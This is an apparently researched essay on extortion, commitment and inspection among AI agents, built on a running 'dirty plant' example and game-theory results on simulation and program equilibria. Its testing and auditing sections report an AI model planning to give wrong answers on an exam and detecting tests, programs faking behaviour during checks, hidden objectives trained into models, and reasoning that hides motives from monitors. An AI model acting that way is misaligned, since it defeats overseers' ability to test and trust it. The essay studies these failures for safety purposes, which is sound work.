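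In the plant example, the outcome depends heavily on who commits first. If the target commits first to refusing, the threatener builds a clean plant and gets 10, and the target loses nothing. If the threatener commits first to building a dirty plant, a target that responds to this commitment pays, so the threatener gets 29 and the target loses 21. If each commits before seeing what the other did, the threatener gets 9 and the target loses 50. The threatener has much less to fear from this clash than the target does, because it ends up only 1 worse off than with a clean plant.

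Some defenders of refusal appeal to updatelessness, following the policy one would have chosen before learning anything about the situation, including what the other side has committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness, like other conditional commitments, seems to prevent agents from making commitments that ignore obvious contingencies. But he argues that each side still has an incentive to make its own decision depend less on the other's. He is writing about future AI systems, and he sees no strong reason to expect them all to settle on the same bargaining procedure.

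In the comments on the post, interstice suggested that an agent might moderate its demands because it has read the other agent's source code and found that a high demand would fail, or because it expects most agents to accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities were important, but added that an agent might equally expect some others to have committed to high demands, which makes it risky to insist on fairness with everyone. He still thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

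The strength of the objection to a policy of refusal depends on how many threateners would build regardless. Suppose k of the 90 have committed to dirty plants whatever the target does. Never paying then costs 500 + 50k, while paying everyone still costs 2,100, so refusal remains cheaper until k reaches 32, about a third of the threateners.

A stubborn threatener also loses 1 each time the target refuses, so threateners should eventually stop being stubborn if the target never gives in. But the loss is small, and they may keep trying for a long time. The target does better if it faces many threateners in turn and can build a reputation. When two parties meet only once, neither has that advantage, and it is hard to say which should expect the other to back down.

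### When the defender doesn't know who attacked

Governments have a related problem with cyberattacks, because the victim often can't tell who was responsible. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender with several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. The defender sees an unreliable signal of whether an attack happened and who was behind it, then decides whether to retaliate. It gains from punishing the guilty party and loses from punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of who attacked.

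The defender is unsure who attacked and the target is unsure of the motive, but in both cases the standard of proof affects who does harm, and therefore what the evidence means. If one attacker in the model becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less. The others then run less risk of retaliation, so they attack more too.

Baliga and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence carried it out through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea already had a reputation for hacking, which made it good cover. A disguised threatener instead wants the target to mistake it for the most respectable kind of owner.

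Better information often strengthens deterrence in the model. Reducing false alarms always does, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can correctly identify who carried out the newly detected ones. But the defender can gain from missing an attack if the defender would not have been confident enough to retaliate against the real culprit, because detecting it would leave the culprit unpunished and make the evidence against everyone else less clear.

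Detecting more attacks can backfire for the same reason. In one of the paper's examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who is guilty. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest produce a signal that it correctly reads as probably Israeli. A second signal can come only from a Saudi attack. Iran retaliates after either signal, and in equilibrium Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

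Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. It can no longer be sure enough to retaliate after an attack that looks Saudi, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, and as these become more common, Iran also becomes less sure that attacks that look Israeli really are. Eventually Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

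Deterrence can also weaken when a defender gets better at confirming what it already suspects. Suppose the United States is willing to retaliate when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, although a quarter of the time it sees this signal when there has been no attack. With the payoffs in the paper's example, North Korea attacks 25% of the time. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of its attacks. When they don't find it, a false alarm seems more likely than before, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate, and North Korea's attack rate rises to 33%.

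A target could make the same mistake. If its investigators learned to find incriminating letters in some threateners' files, it might start to trust owners whose files contained none. The false pass rate could then rise even though the target knew more than before.

A defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance. Baliga and colleagues prove that under the best such policy, no attacker attacks more often than it would without commitment, and the defender retaliates against each attacker at least as often after at least one signal. But the defender shouldn't always retaliate more after every signal. In another of their examples, a weak signal is equally likely whether or not an attack has happened, while a strong one is three times as likely after an attack. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal, but with commitment it retaliates 75% of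 the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. Retaliating after the weak signal deters nobody, because an attacker runs the same risk if it does nothing.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), a shorter piece for policymakers, therefore recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't. This advice doesn't justify paying owners whose motives are in doubt. Mistaken retaliation may hurt a country that has attacked nobody, so punishing on weak evidence makes restraint less attractive. But an owner that builds a clean plant never asks for a payment, so it loses nothing when the target refuses doubtful cases. The strict standard hurts only genuine owners of dirty plants.

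Compromises in doubtful cases are risky too. In the cyber model, a defender can end up worse off after acquiring a weaker weapon, because it will be tempted to use that weapon when it is unsure, and attackers fear the weaker weapon less. The target might similarly offer half price to owners it can't classify. Suppose that 5% of threateners pass the test and collect the full 21, a pass rate just low enough to deter them. If another 10% look doubtful and receive 11, a threatener's expected gain from payment rises from 1 to 0.05 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which is twice the cost of the disguise, so all 90 threateners would build.

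## Inspecting source code and its history

Judging an owner by its conduct means guessing what it would have done if nobody were going to pay. If the owner is a computer program, the target may be able to apply the no-payment test directly by copying the program and running the copy in a simulation where nobody pays. In the running example, a copy of the threatener would then build a clean plant, and a copy of the genuine owner would build a dirty one.

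### Running the test

The inspector has to obtain the code, verify that the owner uses it, choose the worlds to simulate, and interpret what the copy does in them.

A program's choice depends on its code and on data such as its cost estimates and what it has learned about the target. The inspector needs both as they stood when the owner decided to build the plant, because the program that runs it today may only carry out instructions.

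Verification is harder. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, warn that the other party might hand over fake code, or change the real code after sharing it. An online discussion, *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, distinguishes what a system is running now from what it will run later. One reply treats what it is running now as an ordinary fact about the world, which an inspector might discover by connecting a debugger to the machine and copying its memory. That works only if the inspector has the right machine, since another copy elsewhere may be making the decisions. For a plant that already exists, the inspector also has to find out what the machine was running on the day of the decision.

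In the simulated world, the copy must be certain that no payment will follow. If it puts the chance of payment above 5%, a threatener will build a dirty plant, just as a genuine owner would. The simulation must also rule out money from anyone else, such as a buyer who would pay extra for a dirty plant, and give the copy the option of a clean plant.

The inspector can then compare this run with one in which the target pays. An owner that builds dirty only when the target pays has created leverage. If the owner's choice is partly random, the inspector has to repeat the runs to learn how often the owner would have built dirty without payment.

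### How often to look, and what to do with the answer

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out how often someone should pay for a simulation. In their example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and can hire an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, it earns $50,000, which they split. If Bobble has told it to steal, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice can spend $7,000 to simulate the assistant before deciding whether to hire it.

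In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice simulates Bobble five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without simulating, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Without simulation, Alice would expect to lose her savings and would refuse to do business. If simulation became somewhat cheaper, Alice wouldn't use it more often, but Bobble would cheat less.

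The target has to inspect more often than Alice does. Bobble gives up an honest profit of $25,000 for a chance at $150,000, so Alice can safely trust it without inspecting one time in six. The threatener gives up only 1 for a chance at 20, so the target must inspect at least 95% of the owners it would otherwise pay, even if inspections are never wrong.

When Alice learns that the assistant will steal, her best response is to walk away. But the target is still tempted to pay once the plant is running, even if it knows the plant is leverage, so inspection helps the target only if it has already committed to refusing.

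Simulating the other party can hurt a target. Kovařík and colleagues show that in games such as Chicken, a player who always simulates the other can no longer reach the equilibrium in which the other gives way. The other driver can commit to going straight, knowing that the simulator will see this and swerve. A target is safer if it uses simulation to learn why the plant exists and ignores what it learns about how stubborn the owner will be.

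### An agent that suspects a test

Simulation is informative only if the copy behaves as the original would. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Such behaviour can also arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers bred digital organisms and tried to weed out those that multiplied quickly, but the organisms evolved to multiply slowly only during the checks.

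In the paper's example, an AI coding assistant is equally likely to be safe or malicious, and a malicious one would sabotage 1% of its tasks. If the assistant completes 1,000 tests without sabotage, the chance that it is malicious falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious assistant could recognise tests, it would behave well in all of them, and the chance would stay at 50%.

The no-payment test gives a threatener a particular reason to suspect it is being simulated, and that suspicion brings back the hope of payment that the test was supposed to remove. Suppose the simulated evidence indicates that nobody will ever pay, but the copy thinks it may be in a simulation that will decide whether the real target pays the real owner. Building dirty earns its original another 20 if the copy is right, and costs 1 if it is wrong. So the copy builds dirty, and passes as genuine, if it puts the chance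 of this above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

The inspector can reduce the problem by copying situations that the owner actually meets. If many targets do refuse to pay, a simulated refusal need not look strange. But some current systems already notice when they are being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues reproduce reasoning from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 during a biology exam where a high score would supposedly prevent its release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then wrote that this looked like a test of its ethics and submitted correct ones.

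A capable owner may also deliberately conceal its aims from inspectors, so the target should allow for this when it estimates the false pass rate.

### What no general method can decide

An inspector could avoid detection by the program by analysing its code without running it. Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits this approach. If a property concerns what programs compute rather than how they are written, and only some programs have it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether that program has it.

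*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof, which we can adapt to the plant. For any calculation, we can write an owner that carries it out first and then builds a clean plant if the calculation ends. This owner builds clean in a no-payment world only if the calculation ends. An inspector with a perfect general method for the no-payment test could therefore find out whether any given calculation ends. Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this.

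The theorem doesn't rule out an inspector who only has to handle some programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) stress that the theorem applies to arbitrary programs, and that designers can build programs from parts and operations with proven properties. They also recommend limiting the number of steps a program may take. With such a limit, an inspector can run the program to the end in any one simulated world.

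There are still too many possible worlds to test them all. An inspector could in principle check a program of this kind on every possible input, but an input of 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text, has more than 10<sup>90</sup> possible values. The inspector will normally test a small selection and assume that the program behaves similarly on the rest.

Melo and colleagues suggest avoiding most of this work by filtering the program's outputs and replacing any that break a rule. An owner seeking payment could install a filter that blocks a dirty plant unless it would be worth more than a clean one if no payment were offered. The inspector would then need to verify the filter instead of the owner's whole reasoning. But someone has to write the rule, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty. Here, the rule depends on a trustworthy estimate of the value of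 a clean plant that nobody has built.

Proofs may also be impractical for superintelligences, the agents that matter most. Marcellino points out in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* that the "source code" of a superintelligence may well be a neural network, which formal methods handle badly. One commenter questions whether this will remain true of much more advanced systems.

### Inspecting the program's origins

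An agent that rewrote its aims to prefer dirty plants passes the simulation without faking, because it now does prefer them. The inspector therefore has to learn who built or altered the program, when, and what they stood to gain.

Suppose the records show that an owner raised its valuation of dirty plants from 9 to 12 in March. The inspector can run the February version in a world where nobody pays and see whether it still makes the change. A threatener wouldn't make it, because the change would only lead it to build a plant worth 1 less than the alternative by its February values. If the February version does make the change, perhaps as a by-product of correcting its accounts, the new preference isn't a disguise.

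Often a person or a company made the change, and the inspector can't run a copy of them. The inspector has to rely on evidence of their conduct, such as whether the company knew the target's policy and whether it altered programs in the same way for places where nobody paid. So the target may remain uncertain even when the program is completely open to inspection, because its maker is opaque.

A maker can also lose the records, or train a new program with the desired preference from the start. If the target pays owners without a history, threateners will make sure they don't have one. A strict target will therefore refuse such owners, including honest ones whose makers kept poor records.

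### When owners open themselves to inspection

The target usually can't seize an owner's code, so it needs the owner's consent to inspect it. A genuine owner has a reason to agree, because it gains 21 by passing the inspection and loses 1 to the filter.

The economists Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, people's ability to prove what they know can be enough to bring all of it out, a result called unravelling. Suppose three sellers have goods worth 30, 20 and 10, and each can prove the value of its own. If all three stay silent, buyers offer the average, 20, so the seller with the best goods gains by proving their value. Buyers then expect the other two sellers' goods to be worth 15 on average, so the second seller also proves the value of its goods, and buyers can infer that the last seller's are worth 10. By the same reasoning, every genuine owner opens its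 code, and the target can treat a closed program as a sign of leverage.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, review cases where this fails. Disclosure may be costly, or others may not know whether a silent party can prove the truth. Suppose four of the ten genuine owners stay silent for such reasons and the target refuses everyone who stays silent. It loses 6 × 21 + 4 × 50 = 326, not counting the cost of inspections. If the policy keeps threateners away, this is still better than losing 500 by refusing everybody. But in that case only genuine owners stay silent, so a target that took silence as proof of guilt would be wrong every time.

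Disclosure can also reveal more than the owner wants to prove. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, two countries are close to war over territory, and the first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second could let inspectors in, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. A sneak attack is too risky as long as the first country has to guess which place that is. The second country may therefore keep inspectors out even if its army is strong. If the first country thinks that army is probably weak, they go to war, although both could have avoided it.

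Revealing even the fact that the owner wants to prove can hurt the owner. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where a party that reveals everything loses its bargaining position, because the other side then offers only just enough to keep it in the deal. A genuine owner's code shows that it would accept any price above 1 for a filter. A target that has read the code can offer slightly more than 1 instead of 21. The owner therefore gains almost nothing by opening its code, and even a small inspection cost is enough to deter it. The target can prevent this by committing to a price before it reads the code.

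### Disclosing on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each party uses a device that examines the other's device before deciding what to reveal and how to act. The second country's device could reveal the strength of its army only to a device committed to making an acceptable offer and leaving the weak point alone. Similarly, an owner could open its code only to an inspector committed to paying 21 if the owner passed and to making no other use of what it learned.

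They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. These outcomes include every efficient one that meets this condition, so in their model private information no longer has to cause wars. But many inefficient outcomes also meet it, and we can't tell from the theorem which outcome the parties will reach.

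In practice, someone who receives an agent's source code may be able to read its secrets before any conditions apply. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from the code that holds its private information. They also imagine a secure box in which copies of the agents read each other in full but can report only the agreed results. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. For the plant, the box would only need to output whether the owner passed.

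The box doesn't prove that the copy inside matches the agent outside, and DiGiovanni and Clifton list this as an obstacle to their proposal. They also acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems are yet transparent enough for it.

### Auditing present AI systems

Inspectors of real AI systems see less than a full, readable program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program only a set of probabilities about which program it faces. For instance, an inspector might know that a system belongs to a certain family of models, or be able to question it but not see its internals. If a threatener and a genuine owner produce the same probabilities, the inspector has to treat them alike, however much else it knows about them.

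Researchers can measure how well auditors do by planting a secret in a model and asking the auditors to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduced some of the tools for such audits. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used these and other tools on 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They had trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and then trained it not to confess.

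The auditor was an AI system based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings of text, which the audited model continued without the usual chat format.

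On the versions that were easiest to audit, tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of these tools, which altered the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty, lowered success across all versions to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool could surface useful evidence, the auditor might not benefit, because it rarely used the tool or couldn't tell the evidence from noise.

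The auditor's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Some versions had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations in which a model behaved that way. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of audits of the versions trained on documents. The tool helped much less with those trained on conversations, and hardly at all when these had also received the more effective training against confessing. An auditor that doesn't know how a model acquired its aims will therefore struggle to judge how much a clean result means.

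If we count a missed behaviour as a false pass, the best tool's false pass rate was 42%, far above the 5% that the target can allow. The comparison is rough, because the target knows what it is looking for and these auditors did not. A stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 might also do better. But ten guesses is generous, and a real threatener would have more to gain from staying hidden than these models did.

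Many AI systems also write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning can omit the motive. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research in which models' stated reasoning appeared faithful but left out key factors. An owner's program might accurately list the advantages of a dirty plant without mentioning that it expects the target to pay for a filter. Reasoning that mentions the payment as a motive is strong evidence of leverage, but reasoning that leaves it out is only weak evidence of a genuine project.

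Stated reasoning is also becoming harder to use. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well observers could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, compared with OpenAI's earlier models. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning down. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning is still legible and informative.

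Davies and Bearman warn that training a model not to write certain things in its reasoning may teach it to hide bad intentions instead of giving them up. They want developers to let qualified outsiders see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of a model's design. They also want developers to publish measures of how readable and faithful the reasoning is, and how much it helps monitors catch harmful behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each disclosed only some of this, and outsiders can rarely repeat the companies' own tests.

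## Commitments between programs that read each other

If inspection worked perfectly, a target and an owner could each make its own conduct depend on what it read in the other's code. Contracts already work roughly this way, because a contract binds each party only if the other signs. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives another example, in which sellers promise to match their competitors' prices. Undercutting then wins no customers, so all the sellers can charge the monopoly price.

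*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that acts for them. It builds on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In a program equilibrium, no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs. The theory assumes that the code each program reads is the code that will run.

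His main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Duclaux and colleagues use, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so players who choose their actions directly both defect and get 0.

Now suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If a player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch.

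### Sturdier programs

Comparing texts is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program is enough to make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the first program does.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaced the comparison with logic. Its simplest program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program might seem stuck, because each one's proof about the other depends on the other's proof about it.

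Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. If a proof system can prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the claim itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies this to the claim that the program cooperates with its copy. If that claim has a proof, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes the claim true. The system can prove this conditional from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the claim. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

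Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but Duclaux and colleagues confirm that the argument still works if the program considers only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. Nobody can exploit such a program if its proof system proves only true statements, because the program cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler program that runs its opponent. Two programs that only simulated each other would never finish, because each simulation would start another. His program therefore has a small probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its action. When the program plays a copy of itself, one of the nested copies eventually cooperates without running a simulation, and the programs above it all cooperate in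 turn. If ε is 5%, this takes 20 programs on average.

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* criticizes programs that simulate each other because they can take a long time to run. But these programs work against code that is hard to interpret, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that they also cooperate with programs that rely on proof. Simulation is less useful with three or more players. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), each program would then have to simulate two others, each of which would usually simulate two more, so the number of simulations could grow without end.

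### A program that tries to pay only genuine owners

In the running example, whose figures are all invented, the target could write the no-payment test into its program by having it pay 21 if the owner's program would build a dirty plant even against a program that never pays. A genuine owner would pass this test, and a threatener whose program builds a dirty plant only when it expects payment would fail.

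The threatener can get around this by submitting a program that always builds dirty. The target's program checks what the threatener's program would do against a program that never pays, finds that it would build dirty, and pays. The threatener ends up with 29, instead of the 10 it would have got from a clean plant. It hasn't faked anything, because its program would build dirty without payment. The motive lies in the threatener's choice of program, since it chose that one because it expected the target to pay.

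If every owner submits a program that always builds dirty, they all pass the test, and the target loses as much as it would if it paid everyone without testing.

The target has to apply the no-payment test to the author's earlier choice of program, just as it would to an agent's decision to rewrite its own aims. Reading the code more closely wouldn't help, because a genuine owner might submit exactly the same text.

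The flawed test also makes threateners more dangerous. It rejects programs that would build clean when they expect no payment, and rewards programs that would do the harm regardless. To pass, a threatener has to give up its ability to back down, so if the target later stops paying, the harm continues.

### What programs can enforce

Tennenholtz also proved a general result of the kind economists call a folk theorem. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest that the others can force on it by acting together. Any outcome that players can reach by their choices of action, and that gives each of them at least this minimum, is the result of some program equilibrium. To enforce the outcome, all the players submit the same program text, which specifies what each of them will do and how they will punish anyone whose text differs. Older folk theorems relied on players meeting repeatedly,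 but programs can enforce these outcomes in a single round.

We can treat the plant as a game in which the threatener builds clean or dirty, and the target decides whether it would pay for a filter on a dirty plant. The threatener can always get 10 by building clean, and the target can always limit its loss to 21 by being ready to pay. So the theorem allows any outcome in which the threatener gets at least 10 and the target at least −21.

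The peaceful outcome, with no harm and no payment, gives the threatener 10 and the target 0, and extortion gives them 29 and −21, so both qualify. In the peaceful equilibrium, the target's program refuses to pay no matter what program the threatener submits. In the extortion equilibrium, the threatener's program builds dirty no matter what program the target submits.

The theorem even allows outcomes with a lot of pointless harm. If the programs make the threatener build dirty 43% of the time and the target pay for 5% of the dirty plants, the threatener averages 10 and the target about −20.9. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, although an unfiltered plant operates about 41% of the time.

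Transparency allows the parties to enforce an agreement, but it doesn't determine which one. Neither peace nor extortion requires the programs to read each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a pair of fixed actions is stable in the original game, programs that always take those actions are also stable, however much of each other they can read. Submitting a program also benefits the target by preventing it from changing its mind once the plant is running.

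### Stubborn and flexible programs

To see how the parties might reach one equilibrium or the other, suppose the target chooses between a program that never pays and one that pays if it can prove that the plant will be dirty. The threatener chooses among three programs. The table lists the threatener's result and then the target's, assuming that the programs can search for proofs of any length.

| Threatener's program | Target never pays | Target pays if it can prove the plant will be dirty |
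|---|---|---|
| Always builds dirty | 9, −50 | 29, −21 |
| Builds dirty only if it can prove the target will pay | 10, 0 | 29, −21 |
| Builds clean only if it can prove the target will refuse | 10, 0 | 9, −50 |

When the target's flexible program meets a threatener that builds a dirty plant only if it can prove the target will pay, the result is extortion. If the system could prove that the plant will be dirty and the target will pay, each program would act on the proof and make it true. Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists. The same kind of reasoning leads to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it leads the target to make a payment it could have avoided by refusing outright.

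If the threatener instead builds a clean plant only if it finds proof that the target will refuse, neither program finds the proof it searches for. The target will refuse if its own search fails, so to prove refusal the threatener would have to prove that the target's search fails. A consistent system of this kind can't prove that a claim has no proof, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. Both programs fall back on their defaults, and the plant runs without a filter. If proofs are limited in length, the threatener might find one, but Duclaux and colleagues note that proving that a search fails may take longer than the search itself, though how much longer is an open problem.

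When programs simulate each other, the outcome also depends on an arbitrary detail. Suppose the target pays if its simulation shows a dirty plant, and the threatener builds a dirty plant if its simulation shows payment. At least one of them needs an unconditional action, or the simulations never end. If only the target has one, which is to refuse, the plant is clean. If only the threatener has one, which is to build dirty, the target pays. If each takes its unconditional action with the same small probability, the threatener builds dirty about half the time and the target is willing to pay about half the time. Their random choices are independent, so about a quarter of the time the plant is dirty and nobody pays for a filter.

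In every stable pair of programs in the table, one program ignores what the other does and the other adapts. Each party would prefer to have the program that doesn't adapt, so DiGiovanni's objection that either party can commit and leave the other to adjust also applies to programs.

### Why it can be better to be simulated

Chicken is not the only game in which simulating the other party puts a player in the weaker position. Kovařík and colleagues give another, in which one player chooses up or down and the other chooses left or right:

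| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The second player does better by choosing left, whatever the first player does. The first player expects this and chooses down, so the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. Now suppose the first player can simulate the second for free. The second can choose right, knowing that the first will see this and choose up. The first then gets 1 and the second gets 2, so the ability to simulate halves the first player's payoff. Both equilibria exist if simulation is free, but the old one disappears if someone pays the first player to simulate.

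The plant works the same way, because the party being simulated effectively commits first. The target therefore benefits from making its policy easy to simulate, and a threatener from making its stubbornness easy to see.

Kovařík and colleagues also prove that simulation that requires few resources can make both parties better off when a lack of trust is the only obstacle between them. The result requires that both do better when the simulated party commits first than in any equilibrium without simulation. Alice and the company that might have stolen her savings met this condition, but the target here does not, because it loses 21 when the threatener commits first and nothing in the peaceful equilibrium. Their model also assumes that a simulator always takes its best response to what it learns, so it doesn't cover a target that commits to refusing before it simulates the threatener.

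Being simulated also carries risks. In another of their examples, two partners could earn 100 each from a joint business, but one can simulate how the other will choose a password and then steal the profits. The other foresees this and declines. A target that wants threateners to predict its refusals should therefore publish its rule for payments and keep the rest of its code private.

### What might favour the peaceful outcome

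A threatener that doesn't know which of the two target programs it faces has a good reason to build dirty only with proof of payment, because that program does at least as well as the other two in both columns of the table. If threateners use it, the target does best by never paying, which leads to peace. But this depends on which programs the target can use. Against the flawed test, which pays any program that would build dirty without payment, always building dirty brings 29, while building dirty only with proof of payment brings 10. A target that wants peace should therefore avoid rewarding threateners for ignoring its policy.

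The peaceful outcome also wastes less. If we measure all the payoffs in money, they add up to 10 under peace and 8 under extortion, since the parties lose 1 on the less suitable plant and 1 on the filter. An agreement to choose whichever outcome has the greater total would therefore lead to peace. But the threatener gets 29 from extortion, so it has no reason to sign.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated whether successful programs would spread and lead a population to a good equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They used eight programs, including one that cooperates only with proof of cooperation. Programs that earned more than average became more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of the populations ended in full cooperation.

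That is encouraging for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players prefer cooperation to mutual defection, but the plant case is different because the threatener prefers extortion. Suppose threateners and targets each copy whichever of their own kind are doing best. When a plant is dirty, targets that pay do better than those that refuse, so paying spreads as long as any dirty plants remain. Once more than 5% of targets pay, building dirty plants spreads too, so extortion stays away only if threateners stop building them before that point.

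Parties that can't settle on an outcome may still be able to make a clash less damaging. Proposals called safe Pareto improvements aim to do this.

### Seeing only part of the other program

Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much their eight programs could learn about each other. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about the other program's identity that the available information removes. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that the other was one it would cooperate with under full transparency.

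Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required 80% confidence and learned about each other's behaviour, no equilibrium was fully cooperative at 47% transparency, but at 48% such an equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed 14% transparency if they learned about behaviour and 7% if they learned about code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

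These thresholds come from a small set of programs and one game, so they are weak evidence of how much an owner and a target would need to see. Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result about players who can swap programs without detection. For example, if the target sees only how the owner's program behaves on a set of tests, the owner can replace it with one that passes the same tests and acts differently elsewhere. If both players can always make such swaps, equilibria in which each player submits a single program give only the outcomes that were already stable when players chose their actions directly. Inspection that covers only the tests may therefore add nothing that the parties can enforce.

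### Language models as players

For a long time, few people could test these ideas on programs more complicated than the ones in the theory. In a 2013 tournament, entrants submitted programs that could read each other's source code, and the three most successful programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave them 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, then ran the programs to check. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

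The target would ask a similar question about an owner's program and a partner that never pays. If the target relied on a model's reading and the model wrongly passed 12% of threateners, that error rate would be well above the 5% limit. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

In a second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The programs played ten rounds of a game, and then each agent could read the other's program and write a new one. They did this ten times in each of ten runs. Some agents were told only to maximise their own score. Others were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others were free to deceive whenever it helped.

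Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. The agents allowed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they wrote a significant number of programs that seemed mainly meant to mislead, but they didn't score much higher than their opponents. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, but the agents kept adapting. GPT-4o judged that only 9.9% of the programs from the second round on showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

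So the agents that wrote the programs did most of the adapting, while the programs themselves became less responsive to code. A target that read only the latest program would have missed much of the reasoning behind it, which is another reason to examine how the author chose that program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kind of agent would take over if the successful ones multiplied. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of honest cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable. In the other game, players moved around a grid collecting coins, and a player lost 2 points whenever the opponent took a coin of that player's colour. Agents that played only for their own score took over in this game. Neither game let a player prepare a harm and ask for payment, so these results are only indirect evidence about extortion.

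*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with strategies written in ordinary English. One player reads the other's strategy and decides whether to split a sum of money or keep it all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged what each of nine strategies would do when paired with each of the others and with a copy of itself. With the sum Glass used, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as they lost by giving one. The most successful strategy was to share only with those who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth and always keeping the money came last.

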